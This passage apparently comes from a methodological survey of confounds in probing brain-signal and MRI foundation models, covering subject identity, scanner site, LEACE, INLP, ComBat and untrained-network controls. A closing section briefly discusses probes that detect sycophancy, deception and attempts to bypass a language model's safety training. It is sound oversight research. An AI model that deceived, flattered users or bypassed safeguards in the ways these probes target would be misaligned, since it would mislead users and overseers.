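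Part of the increase may be an artefact. Lin and colleagues analysed features pooled from the test folds of five separately trained copies when they fine-tuned the models on altered recordings. If they did the same here, each person's vectors come from only one copy, so differences between copies would count as differences between people. This would affect the label share less, because every copy processed both classes.

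Probes on successive layers could also identify people well by the second or third block. The audit's baseline was random numbers rather than an untrained network, so it can't show whether pretraining produced this early identity information.

### Removing the person with LEACE

Deleting the first coordinate would make Anna and Ben indistinguishable but leave the state readable. Lin and colleagues used *LEACE*, a method from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), to test whether identity could be removed from real representations in the same way.

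The method relies on the fact that a linear classifier can't predict an attribute better than a constant guess if and only if every class of the attribute has the same mean vector. For any convex loss, the classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if every point were moved to the mean of its class. If the class means are all the same, this would put every point in the same place, so the classifier couldn't beat a constant guess.

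LEACE makes the means coincide with the formula

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *m*)

It works in four steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean *m*.
2. Multiply by *W*, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated.
3. Use the projection *P* to pick out the part of the vector that lies in directions where the class means differ.
4. Undo the rescaling with *W*⁺ and subtract the result from the original vector.

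Belrose and colleagues prove that this map changes the vectors less on average than any other linear map (with a constant shift) that equalises the means. With *k* people, it removes up to *k* − 1 directions, which is up to 35 of LaBraM's 200 for the arithmetic data and up to 64 for the dementia data.

The table gives the balanced accuracy with which probes named the person before and after erasure, and the change in balanced accuracy on the label, in points:

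| Model | Dataset (chance) | Before | After, linear probe | After, nonlinear probe | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | Arithmetic (2.8%) | 79.6% | 0.0% | 1.6% | +12.0 |
| | Sleep (2.8%) | 73.2% | 0.1% | 4.3% | +1.9 |
| | Dementia (1.5%) | 93.4% | 0.3% | 1.5% | – |
| | Stress (5.9%) | 64.7% | 4.2% | 6.9% | – |
| CBraMod | Arithmetic (2.8%) | 70.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | +6.0 |
| | Sleep (2.8%) | 73.2% | 0.4% | 5.5% | +0.9 |
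| | Dementia (1.5%) | 90.6% | 0.3% | 1.4% | – |
| | Stress (5.9%) | 59.0% | 4.0% | 5.2% | – |
| REVE | Arithmetic (2.8%) | 99.5% | 0.0% | 3.3% | +7.4 |
| | Sleep (2.8%) | 97.3% | 1.1% | 56.4% | +7.4 |
| | Dementia (1.5%) | 99.4% | 0.6% | 11.5% | – |
| | Stress (5.9%) | 98.0% | 5.3% | 40.0% | – |

Lin and colleagues conclude that identity lies on a removable linear axis. That fits the results for LaBraM and CBraMod, but a small neural network could still identify more than half the people from REVE's representations of sleep data after erasure. Erasure equalises the means of different people's vectors but leaves other differences in place. If one person's vectors cluster tightly around the common mean and another's scatter widely, a nonlinear probe can tell them apart.

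The label gains on the arithmetic data are the audit's main evidence that identity interferes with decoding content. A probe trained on a few dozen people can fit chance differences between them instead of signs of the state, and erasure probably helps by removing many of those differences. But the gains come from 72 recordings, two per person, so each recording changes the score by 1.4 points, and a 6-point gain is about four recordings. LaBraM's 12-point gain had a standard deviation of 7.4 points across seeds.

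Lin and colleagues also say that erasure closed the gap to the standard features, but this is true only for LaBraM. Adding the gains to the earlier scores gives about 87.5% for LaBraM, 82.9% for REVE and 76.8% for CBraMod, compared with 84.7% for the standard features, which were scored without erasing identity.

The result recurred on three more datasets with accepted markers, covering arithmetic, imagined movement and responses to sounds. All nine changes were gains, from 4 to 27 points. On two datasets without an accepted marker, five of six changes were negative, the worst being −18.4 points. Lin and colleagues report *p* = 0.00024 for twelve gains out of twelve, counting the original arithmetic data, but this treats three models tested on the same people as independent tests. If each dataset is counted once, all four would show gains by chance one time in sixteen.

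### What the eraser had already seen

On the arithmetic data, guessing would identify the right person 2.8% of the time, but the linear probe scored 0.0% with all three models. A probe that does worse than guessing must have learned something reliably wrong, probably because the eraser was fitted on all the windows, including those used to test the probe.

Suppose a probe trains on four-fifths of each person's windows and is tested on the rest. The eraser has forced each person's mean over all the windows to equal *m*, so the two parts must balance:

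4 × (training mean − *m*) + (test mean − *m*) = 0

If Anna's training windows happen to lie slightly to the right of *m*, her test windows lie four times as far to the left. The probe then learns to associate Anna with the right side, even though her test windows are on the left. An eraser fitted only on the training windows would not cause this, and the probe would score about 2.8%.

*How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* reports the same symptom with a different method of removing a confound. Accuracy fell below chance when the researchers removed the confound from the whole dataset, and recovered when they removed it separately in each fold. The artefact would also lower the nonlinear scores, so those scores may understate how much subject identity remains.

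Even a score at chance would be weak evidence. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a fully fitted linear probe scores exactly at chance, by construction, on the data used to fit the eraser, and that this reveals nothing about new data.

The same choice affects the label gains. Lin and colleagues erased identity before cross-validating by person, and they removed one fewer direction than the total number of people. The eraser had therefore used the test people's recordings and identities, though not their labels (resting or calculating). As a result, the test no longer simulates a new person whose data the system has never used.

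This erasure also makes the task easier. It moves the average of each test person's windows to the common mean, so a linear probe's average scores for that person's resting and arithmetic windows must fall on opposite sides of the overall average. The task is then close to picking which of one person's two recordings is the arithmetic one, which is easier than judging a single recording alone. This doesn't guarantee a gain, and some datasets got worse, but it can enlarge a gain where a shared response exists.

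Anyone who wanted the same benefit in use would need to record the new person in both states, refit the eraser with them included and retrain the probe. The states would also have to come in the right proportions. If *b*(*s*) is a person's mean at rest, *d* the change that arithmetic produces in everyone, and *q*(*s*) the fraction of that person's windows spent on arithmetic, then

*m*(*s*) = *b*(*s*) + *q*(*s*)*d*

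If everyone spends a quarter of the time on arithmetic, *d* contributes equally to every person's mean and erasure does not remove it. A brain–computer interface with a fixed calibration routine could meet this condition. But if the new person has only rested, their mean differs from the others' partly along *d*, and the eraser removes part of the response it was supposed to preserve. Fitting the eraser on the training people alone would avoid this problem, but the eraser would then remove only the directions in which those people differ, and a new person may differ in others.

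### Why a fixed label disappears too

The blanks in the erasure table are for the dementia and stress data. For a diagnosis, the mean of all patients' windows is a weighted average of the patients' own means:

mean(patients) = Σ P(*s* | patient) × *m*(*s*)

Erasure sets every *m*(*s*) to *m*, so the patients' mean and the healthy people's mean both become *m*. By the equivalence above, no linear probe can then decode the diagnosis. Accuracy would drop to chance whether the original representation contained a true marker of dementia or only identity, so Lin and colleagues rightly leave the change undefined.

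He and colleagues prove a more general version for an attribute that is only partly tied to the label. Suppose an eraser has equalised the means of two attribute groups both overall and among examples with the same label. Every mean then depends only on the label, with values *m*₁ and *m*₀, and the overall means of the two groups differ by

*β*(*m*₁ − *m*₀)

where *β* is the difference between the groups in how often the label is 1. Overall erasure requires this to be zero. If *β* isn't zero, *m*₁ must equal *m*₀, and the label has gone as well. An ordinary eraser therefore has to destroy the linear label signal or leave the attribute readable within each label. The next sections but one return to this conflict with datasets as the attribute.

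He and colleagues propose erasing the attribute only within each label, which works when both attribute groups contain both labels. It would fail for people with fixed diagnoses, because it would move all the patients to one common mean and all the healthy people to another. A linear probe could then separate the two groups even if the diagnoses had been assigned at random, as long as the representation has enough dimensions. Fitting the eraser would also require the diagnoses of the people in the test set.

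Lin and colleagues say that no recording protocol can separate a dementia diagnosis from identity, and that researchers must instead show that the features a model uses are physiological signs of the disease. The first claim is correct for their dataset, in which everyone has one recording and one diagnosis, but it is too strong in general. A study could record the same people before and after they develop dementia, though this would take years and their age would change along with the diagnosis.

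### Whether people change in the same direction

A varying label allows another check, which needs no eraser. For each person, Lin and colleagues subtracted the mean vector in one state from the mean vector in the other:

*Δ*(*s*) = *m*(*s*, arithmetic) − *m*(*s*, rest)

They then averaged the cosine similarity between these vectors over all pairs of people. A value of 1 means everyone's representation moves in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated.

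The average cosine was between 0.07 and 0.15 for arithmetic, depending on the model, and about 0 for sleep deprivation. A cosine of 0.10 is an angle of 84 degrees, so even for arithmetic, two people's representations typically moved in nearly perpendicular directions.

That is still enough for a probe to work with. Suppose each *Δ*(*s*) is a shared part plus a personal part in a random direction. The average cosine is then the fraction of the squared length that is shared, here 10%. Averaging over 29 training people keeps the shared part whole and divides the squared length of the personal part by 29, so the shared fraction of the average is

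0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90/29) = 76%

The probe can find the common direction fairly well, but each new person still changes mostly in their own direction. The sleep data have no common direction, so averaging over more people finds nothing. A decoder calibrated on each person might work there, though it would not transfer to other people. However, each person contributed one recording per state, so some of the individual change may come from refitting the electrodes rather than from lost sleep.

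### The background of the spectrum

Lin and colleagues also looked for the part of the signal that identifies people. The power of an EEG falls steadily as frequency rises, roughly as 1/*f* raised to some exponent. Brain rhythms, such as the alpha rhythm at around 10 Hz, appear as bumps on this slope. They fitted both parts for each electrode:

log₁₀ power(*f*) = *b* − *χ* log₁₀ *f* + Σ *G*ₙ(*f*)

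The height *b* and steepness *χ* describe the 1/*f* background, and each *G*ₙ is one bump. The researchers then divided the background out of the signal, kept the timing of every frequency component unchanged, and gave the altered recording to the models.

Removing the background lowered a linear probe's accuracy at identifying the person by 9 to 19 points with LaBraM and CBraMod on all four datasets. Removing the bumps instead changed it by at most 0.8 points, so the drop didn't come from taking the signal apart and putting it back together. The background carries information about identity in these two models, but it is far from the only part of the signal that does. On the arithmetic data, the probe's accuracy on LaBraM's representation fell from 87.6% to 69.2%, still far above the 2.8% chance level. With REVE, the change was never more than 1.2 points.

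A weakness of this control is that dividing out the background could by itself lower accuracy, because the background makes up much more of the signal than the bumps do, and without it the input is much less like the models' training data. The results on the dementia data suggest that the effect is more specific than general damage. Accuracy at identifying the person fell by 10 to 11 points for the two models, while accuracy on the diagnosis fell by 2.8 points with LaBraM and rose by 3.1 with CBraMod. On the arithmetic data, though, LaBraM's accuracy on the state fell by 8.3 points, so the background also contains some content.

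### Traits that carry over to unseen people

A shortcut can survive leave-subject-out validation only if a probe can read personal traits in people who were not in its training data. Tai (2026) tested something close to this in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, a privacy audit of LaBraM, BIOT and EEGPT. The audit examined what an outsider could learn from a model's vectors if a company released them without the recordings.

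Tai trained decoders to predict each window's power spectrum from its vector, and tested them on people absent from training. The score was the correlation between true and predicted spectra, minus the best correlation from random or shuffled vectors. It was above zero in all eight combinations of model and data. Decoders trained on one model's vectors also worked on another's after a linear map between the two, and the lower confidence bound was at least 0.081 in all six directions. The effect could be weak given that bound, but the models clearly preserve spectral information about new people in partly similar ways.

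In Tai's audit, an outsider could link a vector to a name only if they already had labelled vectors from the same person to compare it with. Tai makes no claim about identifying people outside this reference set, and a classifier can't output a name it has never been given. Adding noise to the vectors made such linking harder but left the spectral information readable.

Leave-subject-out validation may therefore not prevent a probe from using a new person's spectral traits as a shortcut, much as a classifier could use their age. Neither audit shows that a diagnostic probe does this. Tai decoded spectra, not diagnoses, and a window's spectrum reflects the person's current state as well as their stable traits.

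### Separating person and task during fine-tuning

In *DEFT* (October 2026), Deng, Jiang and colleagues try to prevent subject identity from interfering. They found that people can be easier to identify from pretrained representations than from raw EEG. On an emotion dataset, a linear probe identified the person with 23% accuracy from raw EEG and 56% to 86% from four models' representations. On imagined speech, accuracy rose much less, from 24% to between 27% and 35%. A linear probe is poorly suited to raw waveforms, so an untrained network might also produce some of the rise.

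DEFT adds a module between the pretrained model and the classifier. It splits the representation into a "content" branch and a "style" branch, estimating each after subtracting part of the current estimate of the other. Training then rewards four things:

- The classifier predicts the label from the content branch alone.
- Style stays steady within a trial, while content varies more from moment to moment.
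- Style vectors from the same person resemble each other more than those from different people.
- Content and style together can reconstruct the original representation.

The second of these uses the penalty

max(0, margin + Var(style) − Var(content))

which is zero once content varies more than style by the chosen margin. It suits labels that change over time. A diagnosis is as steady as identity, so the penalty could push evidence of it into the wrong branch, and Deng and colleagues adjust its strength on validation data for such labels.

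On people whose data was excluded from training, DEFT raised balanced accuracy by an average of 4.6 points over ordinary fine-tuning across 24 combinations of model and dataset, with a 95% interval of 2.4 to 7.5. The test groups had only two people for imagined movement, three for imagined speech and five for mental arithmetic. The interval accounts for variation between models and datasets, but not for which people were in the test groups.

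Extra capacity doesn't account for the gains. With CBraMod on the arithmetic data, ordinary fine-tuning scored 63.2%, an added module of the same size but without the split scored 66.0%, and DEFT scored 72.9%. Removing identity doesn't seem to be the main explanation either. Deng and colleagues trained linear probes on both branches, with these balanced accuracies:

| Dataset | Model | Task from content | Task from style | Person from content | Person from style |
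|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | CBraMod | 26.2% | 24.6% | 92.1% | 94.5% |
| Emotion | CodeBrain | 26.8% | 26.0% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Imagined movement | CBraMod | 34.1% | 31.8% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Mental arithmetic | CBraMod | 67.1% | 65.0% | 17.3% | 17.7% |
| Imagined speech | CBraMod | 39.6% | 38.5% | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| Depression | CBraMod | 97.6% | 93.0% | 6.3% | 20.0% |

The differences all go in the intended direction, and Deng and colleagues take them as evidence that the branches specialise. But in five of the six rows, the content branch identifies the person almost as well as the style branch does. This is unsurprising given the design, because no part of the training penalises the content branch for encoding identity, and both branches get back the same details about individual groups of channels after the split.

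They also tried to remove identity information directly, by training a second classifier to identify the person and adjusting the representation to make that classifier fail. With CBraMod on the emotion data, this method scored 55.7%, compared with 53.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. DEFT scored 60.1%, even though it left nearly all the identity information in place.

Depression is the exception in the table. Accuracy at identifying the person fell from 37.2% in the original representation to 6.3% in the content branch, while accuracy at diagnosis rose from 92.2% to 97.6%. A network that groups all patients into one cluster and all healthy people into another would produce both changes, because people within a cluster become hard to tell apart. The network could form these clusters using a marker of depression or any other stable trait the patients share, and the drop in identification accuracy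 doesn't show which it used.

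## Scanner site in brain models: untrained networks and raw data as controls

When a probe identifies a person or a scanner from a model's representation, we can't tell from the score alone where that information came from. Rahbar (2026) describes three possibilities in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*: the model may have learned it in pretraining, the architecture may preserve it even without training, or it may already have been easy to detect in the input.

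Two controls help to separate these. For the untrained control, the researcher runs the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. For the raw-input control, the researcher runs it on the data with no model at all. Each pattern of scores favours a different reading:

| Trained model | Untrained copy | Raw input | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | low | training made the attribute readable |
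| high | high | low | the architecture made it readable |
| high | high | high | the input showed it, and the model kept it |
| high | low | high | the input showed it, and training stopped the network from losing it |

The table uses the word "readable" because a network computes its output from the scan and so cannot add information about where the scan came from. Training can only change how easily a simple probe extracts that information. Random weights preserve much of it, because a layer that mixes its inputs in random proportions into many outputs roughly preserves the distances between scans. Two groups of scans that are far apart in the raw data will often still be far apart after several such layers.

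### Six scanner sites and a very small picture

Rahbar used structural MRI scans of people with and without autism from two collections. ABIDE-I supplied scans of 546 people from six sites, and ABIDE-II supplied scans from six other sites. Differences between sites can come from the scanner, its settings or the people each site recruited.

The three models share one architecture, a five-stage network for three-dimensional medical images. One had learned from about 41,000 unlabelled brain scans and another from CT scans, and the third had random weights. Rahbar averaged each stage's output over space to get one vector per person, trained a linear probe on 70% of the people, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The score corrects balanced accuracy for the number of categories *K*:

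score = (balanced accuracy − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*)

Guessing gives 0 and a perfect probe gives 1. With six sites, a score of 0.95 means a balanced accuracy of 96%. With two diagnoses, a score of 0.25 means 62.5%. For age, the score is *R*², the share of the variation in age that the probe explains. These are the results for ABIDE-I:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
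| Site, pretrained on brain scans | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Site, pretrained on CT | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Site, untrained | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Highest score for age, sex or autism, any model | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Pretraining could add little to scores this close to 1. Scores were lower on ABIDE-II, but pretraining didn't help there either. The last-stage scores were 0.87 and 0.79 for the pretrained models and 0.88 for the untrained one.

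For the raw-input control, Rahbar shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels, each a cube about 14 millimetres across. A probe on those 1,728 numbers scored 0.95 for site, 0.33 for sex and 0.07 for age. This test used 331 of the people and a single split. On the same people, untrained networks of three architectures averaged between 0.92 and 0.99 for site.

The site signal was therefore in the scans before any model processed them. Part of it may simply be differences in head position and overall brightness, which would remain after the scans were shrunk. Rahbar did not remove the skull, correct uneven brightness or align the heads to a common template. A study that took these steps would have to measure the raw-input score again.

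The site score kept at least 95% of its value after Rahbar subtracted the effects of age, sex and diagnosis, so recorded differences between the people scanned explain little of it. Unrecorded differences such as head movement could still contribute. Settling that would require scanning the same people at several sites, as Yamashita and colleagues did in work that Rahbar cites. They found that differences in equipment and in recruitment were each about as large as the effects of the psychiatric disorders under study.

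### One split against fifty

Rahbar also looked for any target on which pretraining helped, comparing two pretrained models with the untrained network on three targets (age, sex and autism) at five stages. On one data split, pretraining was ahead by at least 0.05 in five of the 30 comparisons. The largest difference was for autism, 0.241 with pretraining against 0.084 without, or roughly 13 more people classified correctly out of 164.

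That lead shrank to 0.023 when averaged over 50 splits. In these averages, the pretrained network led by at least 0.05 in only one comparison, while the untrained network led by that much in nine. A researcher who ran the untrained control on only one split could easily have reported a benefit from pretraining.

Pretraining didn't clearly improve prediction of any target in this study, so the study can't show that the comparison would have detected an improvement. All the models predicted autism and sex weakly, and Rahbar acknowledges this limit. The limit doesn't affect the result for site, because the untrained network and the raw image both predicted site well.

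### Functional scans and the case for both controls

An untrained network can also lose information, which makes it a poor control when used alone. For 534 people in ABIDE, Rahbar took the correlation in activity between every pair of brain regions, measured with functional MRI, and probed these correlations before and after passing them through layers of random weights:

| Target | Raw correlations | After one layer | After five layers |
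|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Age (*R*²) | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Autism | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Sex | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

A pretrained model that scored 0.30 for age would easily beat this untrained network, but a probe on the model's input data would do better. Rahbar did not test any pretrained models on functional scans.

Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, tested two, BrainLM and SwiFT. ("Batch effect" is a common name for differences due to site, scanner or processing.) They compared the models' representations with correlations between regions on three datasets. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier in per cent:

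| Dataset | Target | BrainLM | SwiFT | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD-200, 9 sites | Site | 93.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| | ADHD | 65.4 | 70.2 | 66.2 |
| ABIDE-I, 17 sites | Site | 84.5 | 88.7 | 67.3 |
| | Autism | 52.1 | 47.9 | 64.1 |
| FBIRN, 7 sites | Site | 54.6 | 44.3 | 34.0 |
| | Schizophrenia | 48.5 | 65.0 | 74.2 |

The FBIRN centres followed a common scanning protocol designed to reduce site differences, which probably explains why site was harder to identify there.

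Tao and colleagues conclude that the models amplify site differences. But they did not test untrained copies, and they compared the models with correlations rather than the raw input. Correlations discard any site difference in the strength of each region's signal. The models may score higher on site simply because they retain those differences.

The ADHD scores look modest but may still depend heavily on site. Two of the nine sites supplied no patients. According to the published counts, someone who knew only each person's site and guessed its more common class would be right for 509 of the 760 people, or 67.0%. Only SwiFT scores higher, by a small margin.

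Tao and colleagues then deliberately made diagnosis match site by taking only the healthy children from one site and only the patients from another. A classifier on SwiFT's representations separated the two groups with 100% accuracy, and did so again when the sites' roles were swapped. When both groups were included from both sites, accuracy fell to 60.8%, below the 73% that guessing "healthy" for every child would have achieved.

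### INLP and ComBat

A researcher who finds a strong site signal may want to remove it. Rahbar compared two methods, neither of which requires retraining the model.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed the first, iterative null-space projection (INLP), to remove attributes such as gender from representations of words. For an attribute with two classes it works like this:

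1. Train a linear classifier, with weight vector *w*, to predict the attribute.
2. Remove the component along *w* from every vector: *x*′ = *x* − (*w*·*x* / *w*·*w*) *w*. The classifier now gives every example the same answer.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors, which has to use a different direction, and repeat until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common class.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of projection on word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Many rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one projection, based on the difference between class means, protects about as well against linear classifiers. This fits the theory behind LEACE, in which making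 the class means equal is enough for that protection.

The second method, ComBat, came from genomics. *Multisite harmonization of diffusion tensor image analysis along the perivascular space* gives its model for feature *v* of person *j* at site *i*:

*y*(*i*, *j*, *v*) = *a*(*v*) + *X*(*i*, *j*)·*β*(*v*) + *γ*(*i*, *v*) + *δ*(*i*, *v*) *ε*(*i*, *j*, *v*)

Here *a* is a baseline, *X* holds traits to preserve, such as age and diagnosis, and *β* gives their effects. The site shifts the feature by *γ* and stretches the remaining variation *ε* by *δ*. ComBat estimates these terms, subtracts *γ* and divides the remaining variation by *δ*:

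corrected *y* = *a* + *X*·*β* + (*y* − *a* − *X*·*β* − *γ*) / *δ*

INLP produces one fixed projection that can be applied to a scan from any site. ComBat requires the site of every scan and enough scans from that site to estimate its two terms. If *X* includes the diagnosis, ComBat also requires everyone's diagnosis, which a clinic wouldn't have for a new patient.

In Rahbar's last-stage representations, INLP lowered the site score from 0.94 to 0.07 and ComBat lowered it to zero. The gains on held-out sites were small, and none was significant for any target. Balanced accuracy for sex rose from 58.0% to 62.6% with INLP and 61.6% with ComBat. ComBat did better than INLP on autism, which Rahbar attributes to ComBat preserving the diagnosis while adjusting for site. If the correction used the diagnoses of people at the held-out site, some of that advantage could come from leakage.

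ComBat also leaves site information that a linear probe can't detect. When Tao and colleagues applied it to the ADHD data, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting the site from BrainLM's representations fell from 93.9% to 27.2%, about the same as always guessing the largest site. A nonlinear classifier still reached 64.0%. ComBat matches each feature's mean and spread across sites but not how features vary together, so a nonlinear classifier can use the remaining differences. Similarly, a nonlinear classifier could still recognise people from REVE's representations after erasure.

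After ComBat, the accuracy of Tao and colleagues' linear classifier on ADHD with SwiFT fell from 70.2% to 60.1%, although they describe diagnosis as essentially unaffected. Such a drop would be expected if part of the original accuracy came from recognising the site.

### When removing site removes the anatomy

Rahbar found a much larger drop in performance in segmentation, where a model labels every voxel with the brain structure it belongs to. Rahbar measured performance by Dice overlap, which is twice the volume that the predicted and reference structures share, divided by the sum of their volumes. Rahbar kept the model frozen and trained only an attached decoder, using data from two sites. The decoder scored 0.84 on four other sites.

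| Directions removed after training the decoder | Dice on new sites |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Site directions, last stage only | 0.84 |
| Site directions, all five stages | 0.18 |
| The same number of random directions | 0.83 |

Overlap fell most for structures deep in the brain. It dropped from 0.83 to 0.004 for the hippocampus, but only from 0.83 to 0.65 for the cortex.

Rahbar concludes that the directions that carry site also carry anatomy. The experiment shows that the decoder depended on those directions, but not that removing them erased the anatomical information, because the decoder was trained on the original features and wasn't retrained after the removal. Ravfogel and colleagues retrain a network's last layer after INLP for this reason. Removing random directions is also a lenient comparison, because a random direction usually holds little of the variation in a representation,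 whereas the site directions may hold a lot. Removing other directions that hold as much variation as the site directions would be a stricter test.

### Datasets that a probe can always tell apart

In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Marzieh Zare trained probes to distinguish a dementia dataset of 88 people from a set of 1,187 recordings made at a hospital in Seoul. The AUROC was 1.000 for all five foundation models tested, even after Zare cut each representation to 50 dimensions and compared equal numbers of recordings from each dataset. When Zare shuffled the dataset labels, the average scores fell to between 0.488 and 0.506, so the probes were not flexible enough to fit any labels.

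The two datasets had been processed differently, which makes the perfect scores less surprising. One had mains interference filtered out at 50 Hz and the other at 60 Hz, and only the first had its signals rescaled to a common spread. Zare repeated the test for REVE after limiting both datasets to the same frequencies and rescaling every window, and the AUROC was still 0.999. Equipment, patients and remaining differences in processing could all contribute to that score. This test had no untrained control, so it can't show whether pretraining made the datasets easier to tell apart.

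Zare did run untrained copies on clinical tasks. The scores are AUROCs, and the last column gives the best result from hand-designed features such as signal strength in each frequency band:

| Task | Model | Pretrained | Untrained | Hand-designed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or no seizure | REVE | 0.793 | 0.691 | 0.739 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | REVE | 0.767 | 0.574 | 0.671 |
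| | BIOT | 0.687 | 0.633 | 0.671 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | BIOT | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.835 |
| Seoul: normal, mildly impaired or dementia | REVE | 0.570 | 0.667 | 0.736 |

The first two rows show that comparison with an untrained network can favour pretraining, which Rahbar's data could not show. REVE's lead over hand-designed features is less certain, because the 95% intervals for seizures (−0.4 to 11.2 points) and for the two dementias (−3.2 to 23.4 points) both include zero.

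Zare used the Seoul data to test whether the representations are useful in a different population. The probes were trained and tested within that dataset, so the test doesn't measure whether a diagnostic probe transfers between hospitals. All five models scored between 0.527 and 0.677, below the hand-designed features. This may be partly because the models received the Seoul signals in volts, without rescaling, so the input values were far smaller than in the rescaled datasets. Pretrained weights suit inputs of a particular scale, so the small values could have put REVE at a disadvantage even against its untrained copy.

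Zare proposes crediting a model with an advantage only if it beats the strongest hand-designed features, the margin is clearly above zero, the test data are unrelated to its pretraining data, and it also beats both its untrained copy and shuffled labels. No model met all four conditions on any task. BIOT scored highest on seizures, at 0.875, but it fails the third condition because its developers had pretrained it on the same dataset.

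### Choosing the layer, and choosing the raw-input baseline

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) adds a control for how researchers choose which layer to probe. A model with twelve layers gives twelve test scores, and reporting only the best one takes advantage of chance. Jeon and colleagues instead chose the layer on separate validation data, then scored it once on the test data. This lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine of 36 cases, a middle layer that had seemed better than the output turned out to be worse.

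They applied all the controls to five public models and one of their own. The table shows balanced accuracy for recognising five stages of sleep and AUROC for detecting the P300, a voltage change about 300 milliseconds after a person notices a target.

| Model | Sleep, pretrained | Sleep, untrained | P300, pretrained | P300, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.596 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.703 |
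| LaBraM | 0.527 | 0.479 | 0.742 | 0.684 |
| EEGPT | 0.552 | 0.584 | 0.588 | 0.641 |
| LUNA | 0.568 | 0.593 | 0.615 | 0.568 |
| LuMamba | 0.565 | 0.601 | 0.628 | 0.581 |
| Their own model | 0.366 | 0.360 | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Signal strength in five frequency bands, no model | 0.51–0.52 | | 0.59 | |

Pretraining clearly helped CBraMod on sleep, and it helped five of the six models on the P300. On emotion and imagined movement, no model beat the five-band baseline. Two untrained copies of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115, so small differences mean little here, and a fair comparison needs more than one untrained copy.

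The architecture of their own model made some information readable without training. A coding error had turned its first layer into a filter that passes only very slow voltage changes. That filter removes most of the rhythms that distinguish sleep stages but preserves slow responses such as the P300, and the untrained copy scored 0.763 on the P300 task.

The choice of raw-input baseline also matters in the P300 results. The baseline that scored 0.59 used signal strength in frequency bands, which discards the timing of the response, so the score understates what the recording contains. The same problem appears in Zare's seizure task, where random combinations of the raw signal scored 0.505 and hand-designed features reached 0.739. So although a high raw-input score shows that the information was easy to read, a low score may only mean that the researcher summarised the input badly.

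### Reading the controls in a language model

When source and label are correlated, a high source score shows that a probe or decoder could use the source as a shortcut, but not that it does. Rahbar's decoder, for example, labelled brain structures well at new sites even though its features identified the site almost perfectly. A high score also doesn't show that pretraining introduced the source signal. If the raw data already reveal the source, better pretraining data may not help, and the researcher has to change the inputs, remove the signal afterwards or collect data in which source and label vary independently.

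A researcher working with a language model can run both controls twice, once to predict which collection an example came from and once to predict the concept. The usual raw-input control is a text classifier based on TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both such a classifier and guessing the most common class.

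A word-count baseline is sometimes hard to beat. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts alone reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic text and on attempts to bypass a model's safety training. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that word counts came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe for one model and within 0.03 to 0.08 for another. But in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a classifier trained on word statistics from synthetic conversations did much worse than the probe on other datasets. The gap may therefore depend on whether the test data share the training data's vocabulary.

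A high score from word counts is also more ambiguous than a high site score from a tiny brain image. Insults are part of what makes text toxic, so a classifier that detects them is partly detecting content. But if the toxic examples all came from one web forum, the same classifier might be detecting that forum's slang.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three language models for individual features, which scored between 0.76 and 0.84. In the untrained control, which used copies of the models with random weights, the scores were 0.60 to 0.68. A language model with random weights still gives each word its own vector, so the average of its outputs retains some information about which words occurred. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that probes on such a model predicted film-review sentiment better than chance. It also suggests finer controls, such as randomising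 only some of the layers or using a copy from partway through training. Randomising only the later layers would keep the learned word vectors and show what the computation after them adds.

*What are They Thinking?* (2026) found that averaging a trained model's word vectors, before any further processing, was enough to detect concepts in texts of a few sentences but not in longer ones. So the same probe might pass this control on long documents and fail it on short prompts.

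A probe that beats both controls may still rely on a shortcut. A trained language model can pick up differences in style that word counts and random weights miss, so the probe could do this by recognising an author who wrote only deceptive answers. The controls would correctly show that training the language model helped the probe tell the answers apart, but only examples from new sources could show whether the probe had learned to detect deception.

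## Holding out whole datasets in medical imaging, and what removing the dataset signal does

Medical imaging has enough public datasets to test probes on new sources directly. In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure in Brain MRI*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) held out each of 17 brain MRI datasets in turn. Most models did badly on the held-out dataset, and Luu and Tuchinov tried to find out why.

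### Seventeen datasets and four types of scan

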